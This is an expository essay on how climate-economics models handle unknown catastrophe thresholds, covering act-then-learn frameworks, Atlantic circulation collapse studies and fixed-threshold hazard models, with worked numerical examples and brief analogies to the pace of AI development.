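# Unknown catastrophe thresholds and the case for early precaution in climate policy and AI

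## How much to cut before the threshold is known

Carbon dioxide (CO2) from fossil fuels warms the planet, and much of the harm comes decades after the emissions. Cutting emissions costs money immediately. Economists use models to weigh that cost against the later harm, and in most of them the harm grows smoothly as temperature rises. A smaller group of models includes a threshold, a level of warming or CO2 beyond which a lasting harmful change sets in, such as the melting of an ice sheet. Nobody knows where such thresholds lie. Research may locate one before it is crossed, or we may learn where it is only after crossing it.

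In a model with a threshold, the near-term hedge is how much more to cut today because of a danger that people may understand better later. Published estimates of the hedge range from modest to very large, and in some models uncertainty about the threshold makes the best policy for today weaker.

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar question. More capable systems bring benefits, but there may be a level of capability beyond which they do lasting damage, and companies and governments have to choose how fast to develop them before anyone knows where that level is. Climate economists have studied such choices for more than thirty years. Whether their results apply to AI depends on what drives those results, so this section begins with how the climate models work.

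### Act, learn, act again

A government that sets a carbon policy this year can change it in ten years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, bases its advice on this. Its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes climate policy as a process that runs over decades, using a phrase from earlier work by Manne and Richels, "act then learn, then act again". The IPCC also drew the process as a tree, with squares for choices and circles for the points at which uncertainty shrinks, but acknowledged that the drawing is a caricature because real decisions overlap.

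Climate policy has to deal with both inertia and uncertainty, the two features of the problem that Parson and Karwat (2011) identify in *Sequential Climate Change Policy*. The inertia arises because power plants last for decades, CO2 builds up slowly and the oceans take a long time to warm. A planner facing only inertia could write out the full schedule of cuts today and stick to it, while one facing only uncertainty could deal with each year's conditions as they came. Because both are present, the planner has to begin before knowing enough, and then correct course.

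Parson and Karwat explain that to capture this, a model needs at least two decision dates, knowledge that changes between them, and a decision-maker who cares about the future. Many climate models don't meet these requirements because they fix the whole path of emissions at the start, so the planner can't change course in response to new information.

Researchers usually compare "learn-then-act", where the truth is known before the first choice, with "act-then-learn", where it is known only afterward. Learning first can never be worse on average, and the difference in expected value between the two is the value of the information. The best first move under act-then-learn is the hedge. In the early studies that Parson and Karwat review, if hardly any early cuts were best in one state of the world and aggressive cuts were best in another, the hedge was a moderate cut, followed by a sharp increase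 or decrease once the true state was known.

Chang (2014), in *DICESC*, uses a climate model with five-year periods. In each period the planner sets emissions without knowing whether the current temperature will trigger a catastrophe, and finds out one period later. If the catastrophe has begun, the planner copes with the damage; if not, the planner sets emissions again, still at risk but knowing a little more about the threshold.

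### What goes into the models

An integrated assessment model links the economy to the climate and computes the policy with the highest expected welfare. The standard example is the economist William Nordhaus's DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy). In DICE, capital, labour and technology produce the world's output, and this production emits CO2. The CO2 accumulates and warms the planet, and the warming destroys a share of later output. In every period, the planner divides the remaining output among consumption, investment in new capital and abatement (cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been).

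The optimal carbon tax is the price on a tonne of CO2 along the planner's welfare-maximizing emissions path. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, point out that on this path the tax equals the social cost of carbon, the harm that one more tonne does. Without a tax, the price of emitting is often zero, which is why economists see pricing as the main task of climate policy. Comparing the optimal tax in the model with and without a threshold also shows how much precaution the threshold adds.

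Because costs come early and harms come late, the decision depends heavily on the discount rate, which the planner uses to compare sums at different dates. A positive rate makes the future count for less than the present. The IPCC notes in its glossary that the choice of rate is debated because it rests on values. A loss of 50 a century from now counts as about 2.6 today at a rate of 3 percent a year, and as about 18.5 at 1 percent.

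The planner also needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for where the threshold lies before new evidence arrives. Lemoine and Traeger's main case assumes that every temperature between the highest reached so far and 4.27°C of warming is equally likely to be the threshold. They describe threshold distributions as "by necessity, guesstimates rather than objective probabilities", and much of the disagreement between models comes from the choice of prior.

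The prior and the planned path determine the hazard rate, which is the chance that the catastrophe begins in the next period, given that it has not begun yet. If the hazard rate stays at 2 percent a year, the catastrophe is on average 50 years away.

Threshold models differ most importantly in what happens to the hazard rate once the system stops moving to new levels. A step hazard comes from moving to a level not reached before and ends when the movement ends, while a state hazard accrues for as long as the system stays at a given level. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An asteroid strike is a state risk because the chance of one grows with every year of exposure. The entry lists AI as perhaps the clearest step risk, though that classification needs a separate argument.

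In economics, Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024) draw the same distinction in *The Economics of Tipping Points*, between a threshold that is fixed but unknown and one that is random. If the threshold is fixed, any level the world has already reached without a catastrophe will remain safe, so a planner can remove the danger by going no further. Stopping does not remove the danger if the threshold is random, because a level that did no harm last year may set off the catastrophe under worse conditions this year.

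### Two ways to find out

A decision-maker can learn about the danger by waiting or by advancing. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a firm, such as an AI company, that can scale a technology up but never back down. The firm learns by waiting when the passage of time reveals something at the present scale. It learns by advancing, which the paper calls learning by doing, when the larger scale itself reveals the promise or the danger. Waiting delays the gains from the technology, while advancing risks a move into harm that the firm cannot reverse. The two kinds of learning can also depend on each other, as in the paper's example of a side effect that becomes visible only after enough time has passed.

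Climate studies have mostly assumed that knowledge improves by itself over time. Using terms from the economist Charles Kolstad, Parson and Karwat distinguish this "autonomous" learning from learning bought through research and learning that comes from the policies and investments themselves. Research costs money but does not push the climate closer to a threshold, so it belongs with learning by waiting.

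In Lemoine and Traeger's model, by contrast, the planner learns that a temperature is safe only by reaching it, so a pause in warming reveals nothing about higher temperatures. Because waiting brings no new information, any hedge in the model has to be justified by the risk of crossing the threshold.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a climate model. A planner gains 8 by taking one step forward, which could be a further rise in emissions or a more capable AI system. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10 steps ahead, and crossing it means a loss of 50. Standing still is safe, so this is a step hazard. The planner can go now or wait one period, which loses 1 per step but reveals exactly where the threshold is.

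Going now gains 8 but carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 50. The expected loss is 5, so the move has an expected value of 8 − 5 = 3.

If the planner waits, nine times out of ten they learn that the threshold lies beyond the step, and they take the whole step. One time in ten they learn that it lies within the step, on average halfway, and they stop just short of it. The average advance is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 of a step. Each step now yields 7 instead of 8, so waiting is worth 7 × 0.95 = 6.65, more than twice as much as going.

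If the news had come before the first decision, as in learn-then-act, the planner would have got 8 × 0.95 = 7.6. Immediate information would thus be worth 4.6 to a planner who would otherwise proceed without it. Having to wait for it reduces that value by 0.95.

Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption | Go now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
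| Starting case | 3 | 6.65 | Wait |
| Threshold known to lie at 5 | 8 | 7 | Go now |
| No news ever comes | 3 | 0 | Go now |
| News takes five periods | 3 | 2.85 | Go now |
| Threshold anywhere from 0 to 100 | 7.5 | 6.97 | Go now |
| News comes only from advancing | 3 | 0 | Go now |

Five steps is also the average distance to the threshold in the starting case. If the planner knew the threshold was exactly five steps away, it would not need to show any restraint. The case for waiting comes entirely from the one-in-ten chance that the threshold is much closer than average.

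Without news, the planner can advance at once, a gamble worth 3, or stand still for good, which is worth 0. Waiting a period and then advancing is worth 7 − 5 = 2, less than advancing at once. The same figures apply when news comes only from advancing, because the planner learns nothing by standing still.

That planner still stops after four steps. After one safe step, nine possible steps remain, so the chance of crossing the threshold on the next is one in nine, then one in eight, and so on. By the fifth step it is one in six, and the expected loss is 50/6, or about 8.3, which exceeds the gain of 8. The planner stops because of the hazard alone, with no prospect of better information. The same kind of restraint operates in Lemoine and Traeger's model.

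The length of the delay matters because each period reduces the yield of each step by 1. After four periods a step yields 4, and waiting is still better than going now, since 4 × 0.95 is 3.8 and going now is worth 3. After five periods a step yields only 3, and 3 × 0.95 is 2.85, so going now is slightly better.

Spreading the same prior over 100 steps cuts the chance of crossing the threshold on the next step to 1 in 100. The expected loss from crossing falls to 0.5, which is too small to justify the loss of about 1 from delaying. Delay is justified only when the range is narrower than about 46 steps. Similarly, in Chang's climate model, the abatement done only to lower the chance of a catastrophe shrank as Chang spread the possible thresholds over a wider range of temperatures.

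The discount rate can also change the answer, even when the danger is the same. Suppose crossing the threshold now causes the loss of 50 a century later. At a rate of 3 percent a year, going now is worth 7.74, which is better than waiting. At 1 percent, it is worth 6.15, which is worse than waiting.

In this example, small changes in the assumptions can move the best policy from no restraint to full restraint. The change is nearly as abrupt if the planner can take part of the step now and the rest after the news. The best policy then goes from no restraint to full restraint as the range of possible thresholds narrows from 50 steps to 43. Full restraint requires a high enough probability that the next step crosses the threshold, a little over 2 percent, and news that arrives soon enough, here within four periods. The loss from delay must also be small enough. If the news arrives after one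 period, waiting is better as long as it loses less than about 4.8 of the 8 that a step gains.

Even a modest chance of learning where the threshold is can justify waiting when the possible loss is large compared with the loss from a short delay. Suppose waiting has a one-in-four chance of revealing the threshold, and otherwise the planner learns nothing and goes ahead anyway. Waiting is then worth 0.25 × 6.65 + 0.75 × 2, or about 3.16, which is still slightly more than going ahead now.

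### From the example to the climate models

Real abatement is rarely all or nothing. The first cuts in emissions are cheap and the last ones are expensive, so the best policy in an integrated assessment model is usually a partial cut that changes gradually with the prior. The example therefore exaggerates how abruptly the best policy changes.

It also builds in a link between today and tomorrow that many climate models lack. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, worked out when the prospect of later news should change what a planner does now. The set-up has two periods, with emissions x₁ now and x₂ later, and uncertainty about how severe climate damage will be. Suppose costs in the first period are a·x₁ + b, and costs in the second are

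c·x₂² + d·x₂ + e·x₁² + f·x₁ + g,

where the values of the letters depend on how severe the damage turns out to be. Today's emissions add to tomorrow's bill through e and f. But the best choice of x₂ is −d/2c, and x₁ does not appear in it. The best choice for today is −(a + f)/2e, using the average values of the letters, whether or not the planner will learn the truth before the second period. Webster proved the general version: if today's action leaves the marginal cost of tomorrow's action unchanged, future learning has no bearing on today's choice.

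This explains why several studies in the 1990s found that the prospect of learning made almost no difference to early emissions cuts, and why Webster found the same in a larger model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the links between periods were weak. In the worked example the link is as strong as possible, because a step taken today can't be taken or refused tomorrow. A threshold in total warming creates a similar link, because each tonne emitted now leaves less room for later emissions. The earlier findings are therefore weak evidence about models with thresholds.

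Even where the prospect of learning matters, it can favour either stronger or weaker cuts now. Early studies suggested that more uncertainty favours stronger cuts and the prospect of learning favours weaker ones, but Parson and Karwat recount later work showing that neither holds in general. Warming may be impossible to undo, but so is spending on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary, and the answer depends on which of these matters more. The worked example leans towards waiting because only the advance is irreversible, and a planner who has waited can always go ahead later at a known price.

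The method of calculation can also mislead. One common shortcut is to solve a model many times with different values for the unknown quantity, then average the resulting policies. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, object that the planner knows the true value in every run, and only the person running the model is unsure. In the worked example, a planner who knows where the threshold is goes straight to the end of the step or to the threshold, whichever comes first. The average of those choices is 0.95 of a step now, but a planner who does not know where the threshold is should take no step yet. Lemoine and Rudik favour methods that compute a rule for responding to whatever has happened by a given date, although these are much harder to run.

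Perhaps the most optimistic assumptions in the worked example are about what the planner learns and how firmly the planner can stop warming. New findings about the climate may come slowly, and they can be wrong for years. Parson and Karwat cite past projections of ozone loss and of the stability of the West Antarctic ice sheet as cases in which apparent progress took researchers further from the truth. Warming also can't be stopped immediately. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, temperature lags behind emissions, so the world can cross a threshold even if the concentration of CO2 stops rising. A planner who wants warming to stop at a given level therefore has to start cutting emissions well before the world reaches it.

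## Keller, Bolker and Bradford on a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm water north and helps keep north-western Europe mild. Greenhouse warming may shut it down, and several economic models use this collapse as their threshold. *Uncertain climate thresholds and optimal economic growth* (Keller, Bolker and Bradford, 2004) combined this threshold with uncertainty about where it lies and the prospect of learning more later.

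Keller, Bolker and Bradford concluded that large cuts in CO2 may be worthwhile to avoid or delay even small irreversible damage, including when the planner expects to learn more. But they also concluded that uncertainty about the damage, and about the CO2 level that triggers the collapse, can lower the near-term abatement that maximizes expected utility (the probability-weighted average of well-being across possible outcomes).

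### How the circulation could shut down

Warm, salty surface water flows north through the Atlantic and gives up heat to the air. As the water cools it becomes denser, and where it is dense enough it sinks and feeds the deep ocean. Keller, Tan and colleagues (1999) explain in *Preserving the Ocean Circulation* that greenhouse gases interfere with this process by warming the atmosphere, which heats the surface water and brings more fresh water to the North Atlantic. Both changes make the surface water less dense, so less of it sinks.

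The circulation also carries salt north. If it slows, the northern water becomes fresher and lighter, which slows the circulation further. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, treat this salt feedback as the main mechanism that destabilises the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). Once the sinking has weakened past a certain point, removing the extra greenhouse gases would not restore the full circulation for a long time.

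Keller, Tan and colleagues estimated the economic damage from a collapse by adding up a few of its effects. The ocean would absorb about 3 billion tonnes less carbon a year, and offsetting that with extra abatement at $20 a tonne would cost about $60 billion, or 0.1 percent of world output in 2100. Lost fisheries might cost between 0.02 and 0.4 percent. An earlier estimate for Western Europe put the damage at up to 3 percent of the region's output, or about half a percent of the world's. They concluded that the total probably exceeds 0.1 percent of world output and could exceed 1 percent, but acknowledged that this involved a good deal of guesswork.

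### When the planner knows the threshold

The planner in the 1999 study faces no uncertainty, which makes the study a useful baseline for the 2004 paper. Keller, Tan and colleagues added a critical CO2 level, above which the circulation collapses, to Nordhaus's DICE model. They took this level from ocean model simulations by the climate scientists Stocker and Schmittner. The level includes all greenhouse gases, converted into the equivalent amount of CO2.

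The critical CO2 level depends on climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of CO2 eventually produces. If concentrations grow roughly as fast as they were growing at the time, the circulation collapses at 776 parts per million (ppm) with a sensitivity of 3.5°C and at 665 ppm with a sensitivity of 4°C. A faster rise in concentrations also lowers the critical level.

Keller, Tan and colleagues then computed the best emissions path twice, once ignoring the circulation and once requiring that it not collapse. The table shows the emissions cuts for each path, relative to a world without climate policy.

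| Policy | Climate sensitivity | Cut in 2005 | Cut in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the circulation | 3.5°C | 10.7% | 13.0% |
| Preserve the circulation | 3.5°C | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| Preserve the circulation | 3.75°C | 13.0% | 18.9% |
| Preserve the circulation | 4.0°C | 14.6% | 22.8% |

In the main case, with a climate sensitivity of 3.5°C, preserving the circulation adds less than one percentage point to the emissions cut in 2005. The difference is much larger by 2125, when the planner cuts emissions by 59 percent, compared with about 17 percent if the planner ignores the circulation. A planner who knows where the threshold is can let concentrations rise for decades and then hold them just below it, at around 840 ppm.

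The model probably understates how early a real government would have to start, because its planner can change emissions without waiting to replace power plants or develop technology. Keller, Tan and colleagues cite estimates that putting in place the technology for deep cuts takes around 50 years, so a government that meant to follow even the model's path would need to start planning and investing immediately.

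Preserving the circulation eventually costs between 2 and 3 percent of world output a year, but a collapse that cost only 0.86 percent a year would be enough to justify it. The smaller figure is enough because the emissions cuts also reduce warming in general. DICE already cuts emissions to the point where further cuts cost more than the warming damage they prevent, so the damage from a collapse only has to cover the difference. Nordhaus had earlier described a catastrophe that would justify stabilising temperature, one that destroyed 60 percent of world output at 3.5°C of warming.

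The 0.86 percent figure comes from comparing costs and benefits along two fixed paths. Keller, Tan and colleagues expected a full optimisation might require somewhat higher damage, and the 2004 paper seems to support this. According to McInerney and Keller (2006), in *What are reliable climate change strategies*, damage of less than 2 percent of world output is enough for the 2004 paper's planner to avoid the collapse when all the parameters are known. Small damage can therefore justify large cuts, but in the 1999 figures most of those cuts come many decades later.

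### What uncertainty changes

In the 2004 paper, the planner no longer knows how much damage a collapse would do or which CO2 level would trigger it. The damage ranges from 0 to 3 percent of world output, with every value equally likely. McInerney and Keller report that the best level of abatement in that model is lower when the damage and the trigger level are uncertain.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose CO2 will rise to 1,000 ppm without any policy. Keeping it 100 ppm below that level costs 1, 200 ppm below costs 4, and 500 ppm below costs 25, because each further cut is more expensive than the last. A collapse costs 10. The planner either knows that the threshold is 800 ppm or thinks it is equally likely to be 500, 800 or 1,100 ppm, which average 800. The table shows the expected total cost of each policy.

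| Policy | Threshold known to be at 800 | Threshold at 500, 800 or 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 10 | 6.67 |
| Hold CO2 at 800 | 4 | 7.33 |
| Hold CO2 at 500 | 25 | 25 |

A planner who knows the threshold can spend 4 on emissions cuts and be certain of preventing a loss of 10. If the planner doesn't know the threshold, the same cuts help in only one case out of three, because the circulation survives without them if the threshold is at 1,100 ppm and collapses despite them if it is at 500 ppm. The expected saving is then 3.33, which is less than the cuts cost, so the planner makes none.

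The result depends on how much damage the collapse does. If the damage exceeds 12, the planner again holds CO2 at 800 ppm. If it exceeds 63, the planner holds CO2 at 500 ppm, a much deeper cut than a planner who knew the threshold would make. Uncertainty lowers abatement here because the damage is modest compared with the cost of staying safe wherever the threshold lies. Damage of 0 to 3 percent of world output is also modest by that comparison.

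In the stepping example in the previous section, uncertainty had the opposite effect because the average threshold lay well beyond the first step. In the CO2 example, the average threshold lies on the path the world would otherwise take, and knowing its position makes the cuts worth their cost.

Uncertainty about the damage probably has a different effect. If the planner will learn nothing more, a loss equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3 percent is nearly the same as a certain loss of 1.5 percent. The uncertainty matters more if the planner expects to learn more, because a collapse may turn out to do little harm, and money already spent on preventing it would then be wasted.

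### What learning changes

Suppose the planner in the CO2 example learns where the threshold is before concentrations reach 800 ppm. The planner then pays for cuts only if the threshold is at 800 ppm, where they work, and the expected cost falls from 6.67 to 4.67. But the information is useful only if it arrives while CO2 is still below 800 ppm and emissions can then fall quickly enough. That is a reason for some early abatement, even though the planner may later relax it.

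Keller, Bolker and Bradford's first conclusion is consistent with this, since they found that significant cuts may be justified even after allowing for learning. Belaia, Funke and Glanemann (2014) later reached a different conclusion. They joined DICE to a model of the circulation and assumed that uncertainty about climate sensitivity would disappear after some time. For realistic sensitivities, the collapse came so late that the planner could wait until the sensitivity was known and then act, and the expected damage was too small to justify precaution. The two studies therefore differ on how soon a collapse could come and how much damage it would do, as well as on the value of information.

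### The best policy on average, or a limit on the odds

McInerney and Keller examined the effect of uncertainty in more detail, using a version of DICE without learning. They treated four quantities as uncertain: the damage from a collapse, climate sensitivity, population growth and CO2 emissions per unit of economic output. Each combination of values leads to a different future, and the planner has to choose a single policy for all of them.

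When each quantity is set to its average value, the best policy cuts emissions by about 60 percent in 2155. Abatement then drops to around 20 percent, because the policy delays the collapse without preventing it. With 2,401 combinations of values, abatement rises steadily from a little over 10 percent in 2005 to around 30 percent in 2155, about half the cut made without uncertainty. Uncertainty seems to make much less difference early on, since McInerney and Keller describe abatement in general terms as passing 10 percent in 2005 and 20 percent about eighty years later, before the paths separate.

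They also found that a model needs more than about a thousand combinations to give reliable results. Earlier studies, including the 2004 paper, used far fewer, so the exact size of the effect in that paper may be unreliable. The more detailed calculation still gives an effect in the same direction.

Without any climate policy, the circulation collapses within 150 years in more than one in three of the modelled futures. Even the best policy prevents very few of these collapses, because it only lowers the average CO2 concentration in 2105 from 850 to 725 ppm and the average warming from 3.6 to 3.3°C.

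McInerney and Keller therefore tried another rule, in which the planner still maximizes expected utility but must keep the probability of a collapse below a fixed limit.

| Rule | Abatement | Odds of collapse within 150 years |
|---|---|---|
| No climate policy | None | More than 1 in 3 |
| Highest expected utility | About 10%, rising to 30% over 150 years | Almost unchanged |
| Odds capped at 1 in 10 | More than 80% within 60 years | 1 in 10 |
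| Odds capped at 1 in 100 | Nearly 90% within 40 years | 1 in 100 |

A rough calculation explains the gap between the second and third rows. Lowering the odds of collapse from 1 in 3 to 1 in 10 reduces the probability by about 0.23. If a collapse costs 1.5 percent of world output a year, that reduction is worth about 0.35 percent of output a year, while the long-run cost of preserving the circulation was 2 to 3 percent in the 1999 study. Reducing warming has other benefits, but evidently not enough to make up the difference. McInerney and Keller thought that a lower discount rate and a better account of technological progress would raise the best level of abatement and reduce the odds of collapse.

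Engineers who design dikes, reservoirs and nuclear power stations often work to a maximum chance of failure, and McInerney and Keller see the circulation as a similar problem. Keller, Yohe and Schlesinger (2007), in *Managing the risks of climate thresholds*, give the main argument for governments to use such a limit. Nobody has sound estimates of the probability of a collapse or its cost, and maximizing expected utility requires both.

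One weakness of the argument is that limiting the odds of a collapse also requires knowing them. McInerney and Keller's figure of 1 in 3 rests on one ocean model that is sensitive to warming. They note that giving equal weight to a model in which the circulation is stable would halve the figure. Yohe, Schlesinger and Andronova (2006), who spread their probabilities evenly over the uncertain quantities, got odds of about 2 in 3 over 200 years without mitigation. A cap of 1 in 10 would call for very different policies depending on which of these figures is right. The cap does avoid having to put a price on the collapse, but it requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and the model can't determine whether that should be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

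Keller, Yohe and Schlesinger also recommend looking for policies that perform reasonably well under many sets of probabilities. This approach relies less on any single estimate, though someone still has to decide which sets are plausible.

### How stable the circulation looks now

Scientists still don't know where the threshold is. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra cite a current estimate of 4°C of warming, with a range from 1.4 to 8°C, but question whether a fixed temperature is the right way to describe the threshold. In their climate model, the circulation survived 5.5°C of warming when CO2 rose by 0.5 ppm a year. When CO2 rose by 2.5 ppm a year, slightly less than the actual rate over the past decade, the collapse began at about 2°C. They had added fresh water to the model's North Atlantic to correct for a bias that makes the circulation too stable, and the results depend on how much they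 added.

The 1999 study also let the threshold depend on how fast CO2 rose, but found that this made almost no difference to the best policy. One reason was that the critical CO2 level changed only a little with speed. Holding concentrations steady for a year would have raised the critical level by roughly 2 ppm 130 years later. If speed matters as much as the new simulations suggest, the study's finding about policy may no longer hold, and slowing emissions early would be worth more than these economic models imply.

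Measurements are not yet decisive either. Instruments across the Atlantic at 26°N have recorded the circulation since 2004, and the National Oceanography Centre's *Latest AMOC data continues to show a weakening trend* (2026) reports that it is still weakening. Rahmstorf and Caesar (2026), in *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC*, calculate a drop of about 1.9 million cubic metres per second over twenty years, from an average flow of around 17 million. That trend is not statistically significant by itself, but they argue that temperature, salinity and other records together strongly support a slowdown due to global warming.

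Other specialists are less sure. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, report on a workshop of 61 experts held in June 2026. The participants broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the planet warms, but they did not agree on whether it has weakened since 1850 or whether realistic emissions could tip it into collapse. They also agreed that statistical early-warning signals are not yet reliable enough to use.

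A planner who put off emissions cuts in 2004, hoping to learn the threshold within twenty years, would therefore still not know it. In 2007, Keller, Yohe and Schlesinger judged that predicting a collapse in time would be extremely difficult. They suggested that slowing climate change even modestly could improve the chances of a timely warning, although it might also make the signal harder to detect.

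## Thresholds whose location is unknown

A threshold that is fixed but unknown creates a pure step hazard, because all of the risk comes from going further.

The economists Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel call this "ignorance uncertainty" in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources* (2012), in contrast to the "exogenous uncertainty" of a random threshold. A planner who faces only ignorance can escape the danger by stopping, so the difficulty is deciding when stopping is worth the cost.

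### Where it is best to stay put

Economic work on environmental catastrophes of this sort goes back to Cropper's *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (1976), which defined a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that reduces society's consumption to zero. The loss is temporary in one version, as with radioactive pollution from a nuclear power plant, and permanent in the other, as when a society accidentally uses up a resource that has no substitute.

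These two examples involve different kinds of risk. A reactor can fail on any day, however long it has run safely. Tsur and Zemel class Cropper's model among those of random events. An underground reserve of unknown size is dangerous only because its owner doesn't know how much is left. In the same year, the economist Murray Kemp studied that situation as a "cake-eating" problem, in which someone eats a cake of unknown size and any slice may be the last.

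Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, applied the second kind of risk to greenhouse gases. In their model, an undesirable event occurs once atmospheric pollution reaches an unknown level. A planner who ignored this risk would steer towards a single best level of pollution from any starting point. For a planner who accounts for the risk, Tsur and Zemel found a range of levels, which they called the equilibrium interval, at which the planner should keep pollution constant by emitting as much as nature removes. If pollution starts outside this interval, it should move steadily to the nearest end.

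An example with invented numbers shows where the interval comes from. Suppose that at pollution level P, a small increase is worth 10 − P per unit, counting all later costs and benefits except the catastrophe. Without a threshold, the planner would aim for a level of 10. Now suppose there is a threshold, equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest level reached so far and 20, and that crossing it causes a loss of 75. The expected loss per unit of further pollution is then 75 / (20 − P).

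| Highest level so far, and current level | Gain per unit of further pollution | Expected loss per unit | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.2 | Let pollution rise |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Stay |
| 8 | 2 | 6.3 | Stay |
| 10 | 0 | 7.5 | Stay |
| 12 | −2 | 9.4 | Let pollution fall |

The interval runs from 5 to 10. At a level of 8, the planner doesn't go up, because the expected loss exceeds the gain. The planner doesn't go down either, because level 8 has already proved safe and retreating to 7 would give up some benefit without adding safety.

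History therefore has a permanent effect, which economists call hysteresis. A world that starts at 2 moves toward 5, while a world that has already reached 8 without harm stays at 8, even if both began with the same beliefs and preferences.

Tsur and Zemel set out the reasoning in more detail in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events* (2004), for a resource that people deplete, such as the water in a lake that also supports wildlife. One end of the interval is the level the planner would choose if there were no risk of catastrophe. The other is where the benefit of going slightly further equals the hazard multiplied by the penalty, so a larger penalty makes the interval wider. If the planner knew the threshold, the exact penalty wouldn't matter as long as it was large enough to deter, because the planner would stop just short of the threshold and never incur it.

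They also find that a planner who starts outside the interval approaches its edge more and more slowly and never reaches it. If the threshold lies beyond that edge, the planner never finds out that the policy was safe. The planner also has no reason to revise the policy after a safe advance. A good plan already specifies what to do at each level if no catastrophe has happened by then, since it applies only in that case. In the example, reaching 4 safely is no reason to go past 5, because the planner chose 5 on the assumption that 4 would be safe.

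### The risk in the next tenth of a degree

Lemoine and Traeger put this kind of threshold into a full climate model. Their main prior puts the threshold at no more than 4.27°C of warming since 1900. They chose that limit so that the expected threshold in 2005 was 2.5°C, halfway between the limit and the 0.73°C of warming in the model that year.

The hazard follows directly from the prior. If the world has reached temperature Tₜ without a catastrophe, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the remaining stretch, which is 4.27 − Tₜ degrees long. Warming to Tₜ₊₁ covers Tₜ₊₁ − Tₜ degrees of that stretch. The chance of crossing the threshold on the way is the share covered:

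h = (Tₜ₊₁ − Tₜ) / (4.27 − Tₜ)

If the temperature stays the same or falls, the hazard is zero because the world reaches no temperature it hasn't already reached. The hazard is one if the temperature would pass 4.27°C.

At 1°C of warming, another 0.1°C carries a risk of 0.1/3.27, or 3.1 percent. At 3°C the same step carries a risk of 0.1/1.27, or 7.9 percent.

| Warming so far | Risk in the next 0.1°C | Chance of getting this far safely from 1°C |
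|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 3.1% | 100% |
| 2°C | 4.4% | 69% |
| 3°C | 7.9% | 39% |
| 4°C | 37% | 8% |

As of 2005, every tenth of a degree in this model had the same 2.8 percent chance of containing the threshold. Each tenth that passes safely is ruled out, and its share of the probability moves to the tenths that remain. The next tenth is therefore riskier at 3°C, even though the climate has not become more fragile. The odds worsened with each safe step in the earlier stepping example for the same reason.

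As common sense suggests, a long safe run is reassuring in one respect in Lemoine and Traeger's model. The next tenth of a degree becomes riskier, but the planner becomes more confident of reaching 3.33°C unharmed. The planner would let warming peak at that temperature even with no threshold in the model, so a threshold above it makes no difference. In 2005, the chance that the threshold lay above 3.33°C was 0.94/3.54, or 27 percent. For a planner who has reached 3°C safely, it is 0.94/1.27, or 74 percent.

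### Why pace alone does not change the total risk

Suppose the world warms from 1°C to 3°C in two steps. The chance of surviving the first step is 2.27/3.27, and the chance of surviving the second is 1.27/2.27. Multiplying them cancels the 2.27 and leaves

1.27 / 3.27 = 0.39.

With twenty steps of 0.1°C, every intermediate figure cancels in the same way, and the result is again 39 percent. The result is also the same whether the warming takes thirty years or three hundred, because a slower pace lowers the hazard in each year but adds years in exact proportion.

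The same holds for any fixed threshold, whatever the shape of the prior. If F(T) is the probability that the threshold lies at or below T, the chance of getting safely from a to b is (1 − F(b)) / (1 − F(a)). This chance does not depend on how long the move takes, so reducing the total risk requires a lower stopping point. The world has a 69 percent chance of surviving if it stops at 2°C and an 85 percent chance if it stops at 1.5°C.

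Slower warming can still be beneficial. It postpones the loss, which matters to a planner who discounts the future, and it gives abatement costs time to fall and researchers time to try to locate the threshold. But if the world reaches the same temperature later and nothing else changes, the chance of catastrophe is the same.

The argument also holds only if the threshold depends solely on the level reached. If fast warming can itself trigger a collapse, a slower pace reduces the total risk even if warming reaches the same level. Simulations by van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra suggest this is true of the Atlantic circulation.

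### Before and after the threshold

In Tsur and Zemel's model, the catastrophe causes a fixed loss. In Lemoine and Traeger's, the loss comes from a change in the climate system, and the planner keeps choosing emissions and investment afterwards. They modelled two such changes, one at a time. The first, which they call a climate feedback tipping point, raises the climate's sensitivity to CO2 from 3°C to 4, 5 or 6°C, for instance because thawing permafrost releases methane. In the second, oceans, soils and forests absorb less carbon, which reduces the flow of CO2 out of the atmosphere by 25, 50 or 75 percent.

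They solve the model backwards, starting with the world after the crossing. Let V₁ be the highest welfare the planner can expect once the climate has changed, and let Sₜ stand for everything the planner has inherited by year t: the capital stock, the CO2 in the air, the temperature and the date. The planner chooses abatement and consumption to make this year's well-being, u, plus next year's discounted value as large as possible:

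V₁(Sₜ) = max [ u + β·V₁(Sₜ₊₁) ]

The factor β converts next year's value into today's terms. Before the crossing, the planner doesn't know which world next year will bring. With probability h it will be the changed one, and otherwise the planner will still be in the old one, with value V₀:

V₀(Sₜ) = max [ u + β·( (1 − h)·V₀(Sₜ₊₁) + h·V₁(Sₜ₊₁) ) ]

This leaves out the planner's possible dislike of poorly understood probabilities, which the working paper also covers. V₁ already includes the planner's best response to the new climate, so the loss from crossing the threshold, V₀ − V₁, is smaller than it would be if policy stayed the same.

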